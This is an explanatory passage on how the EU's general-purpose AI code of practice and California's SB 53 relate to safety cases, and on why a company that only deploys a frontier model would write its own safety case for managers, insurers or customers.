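The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to requiring a safety case, though it doesn't use the term. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs agrees to explain, in a report on each such model, why the risks are acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. The developer also has to state the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. It has to update the report if something seriously undermines the explanation, such as new tools for the model or a serious incident.

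California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer could meet these duties without arguing that its model is safe enough.

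Both sets of rules apply to the companies that develop frontier models. The hypothetical company only uses a frontier model, so it would write its safety case for its own managers, and perhaps for an insurer or a large customer. It can use the developer's published reports as evidence about the model, but those reports don't cover which keys are in the company's password store or who can raise its spending cap.
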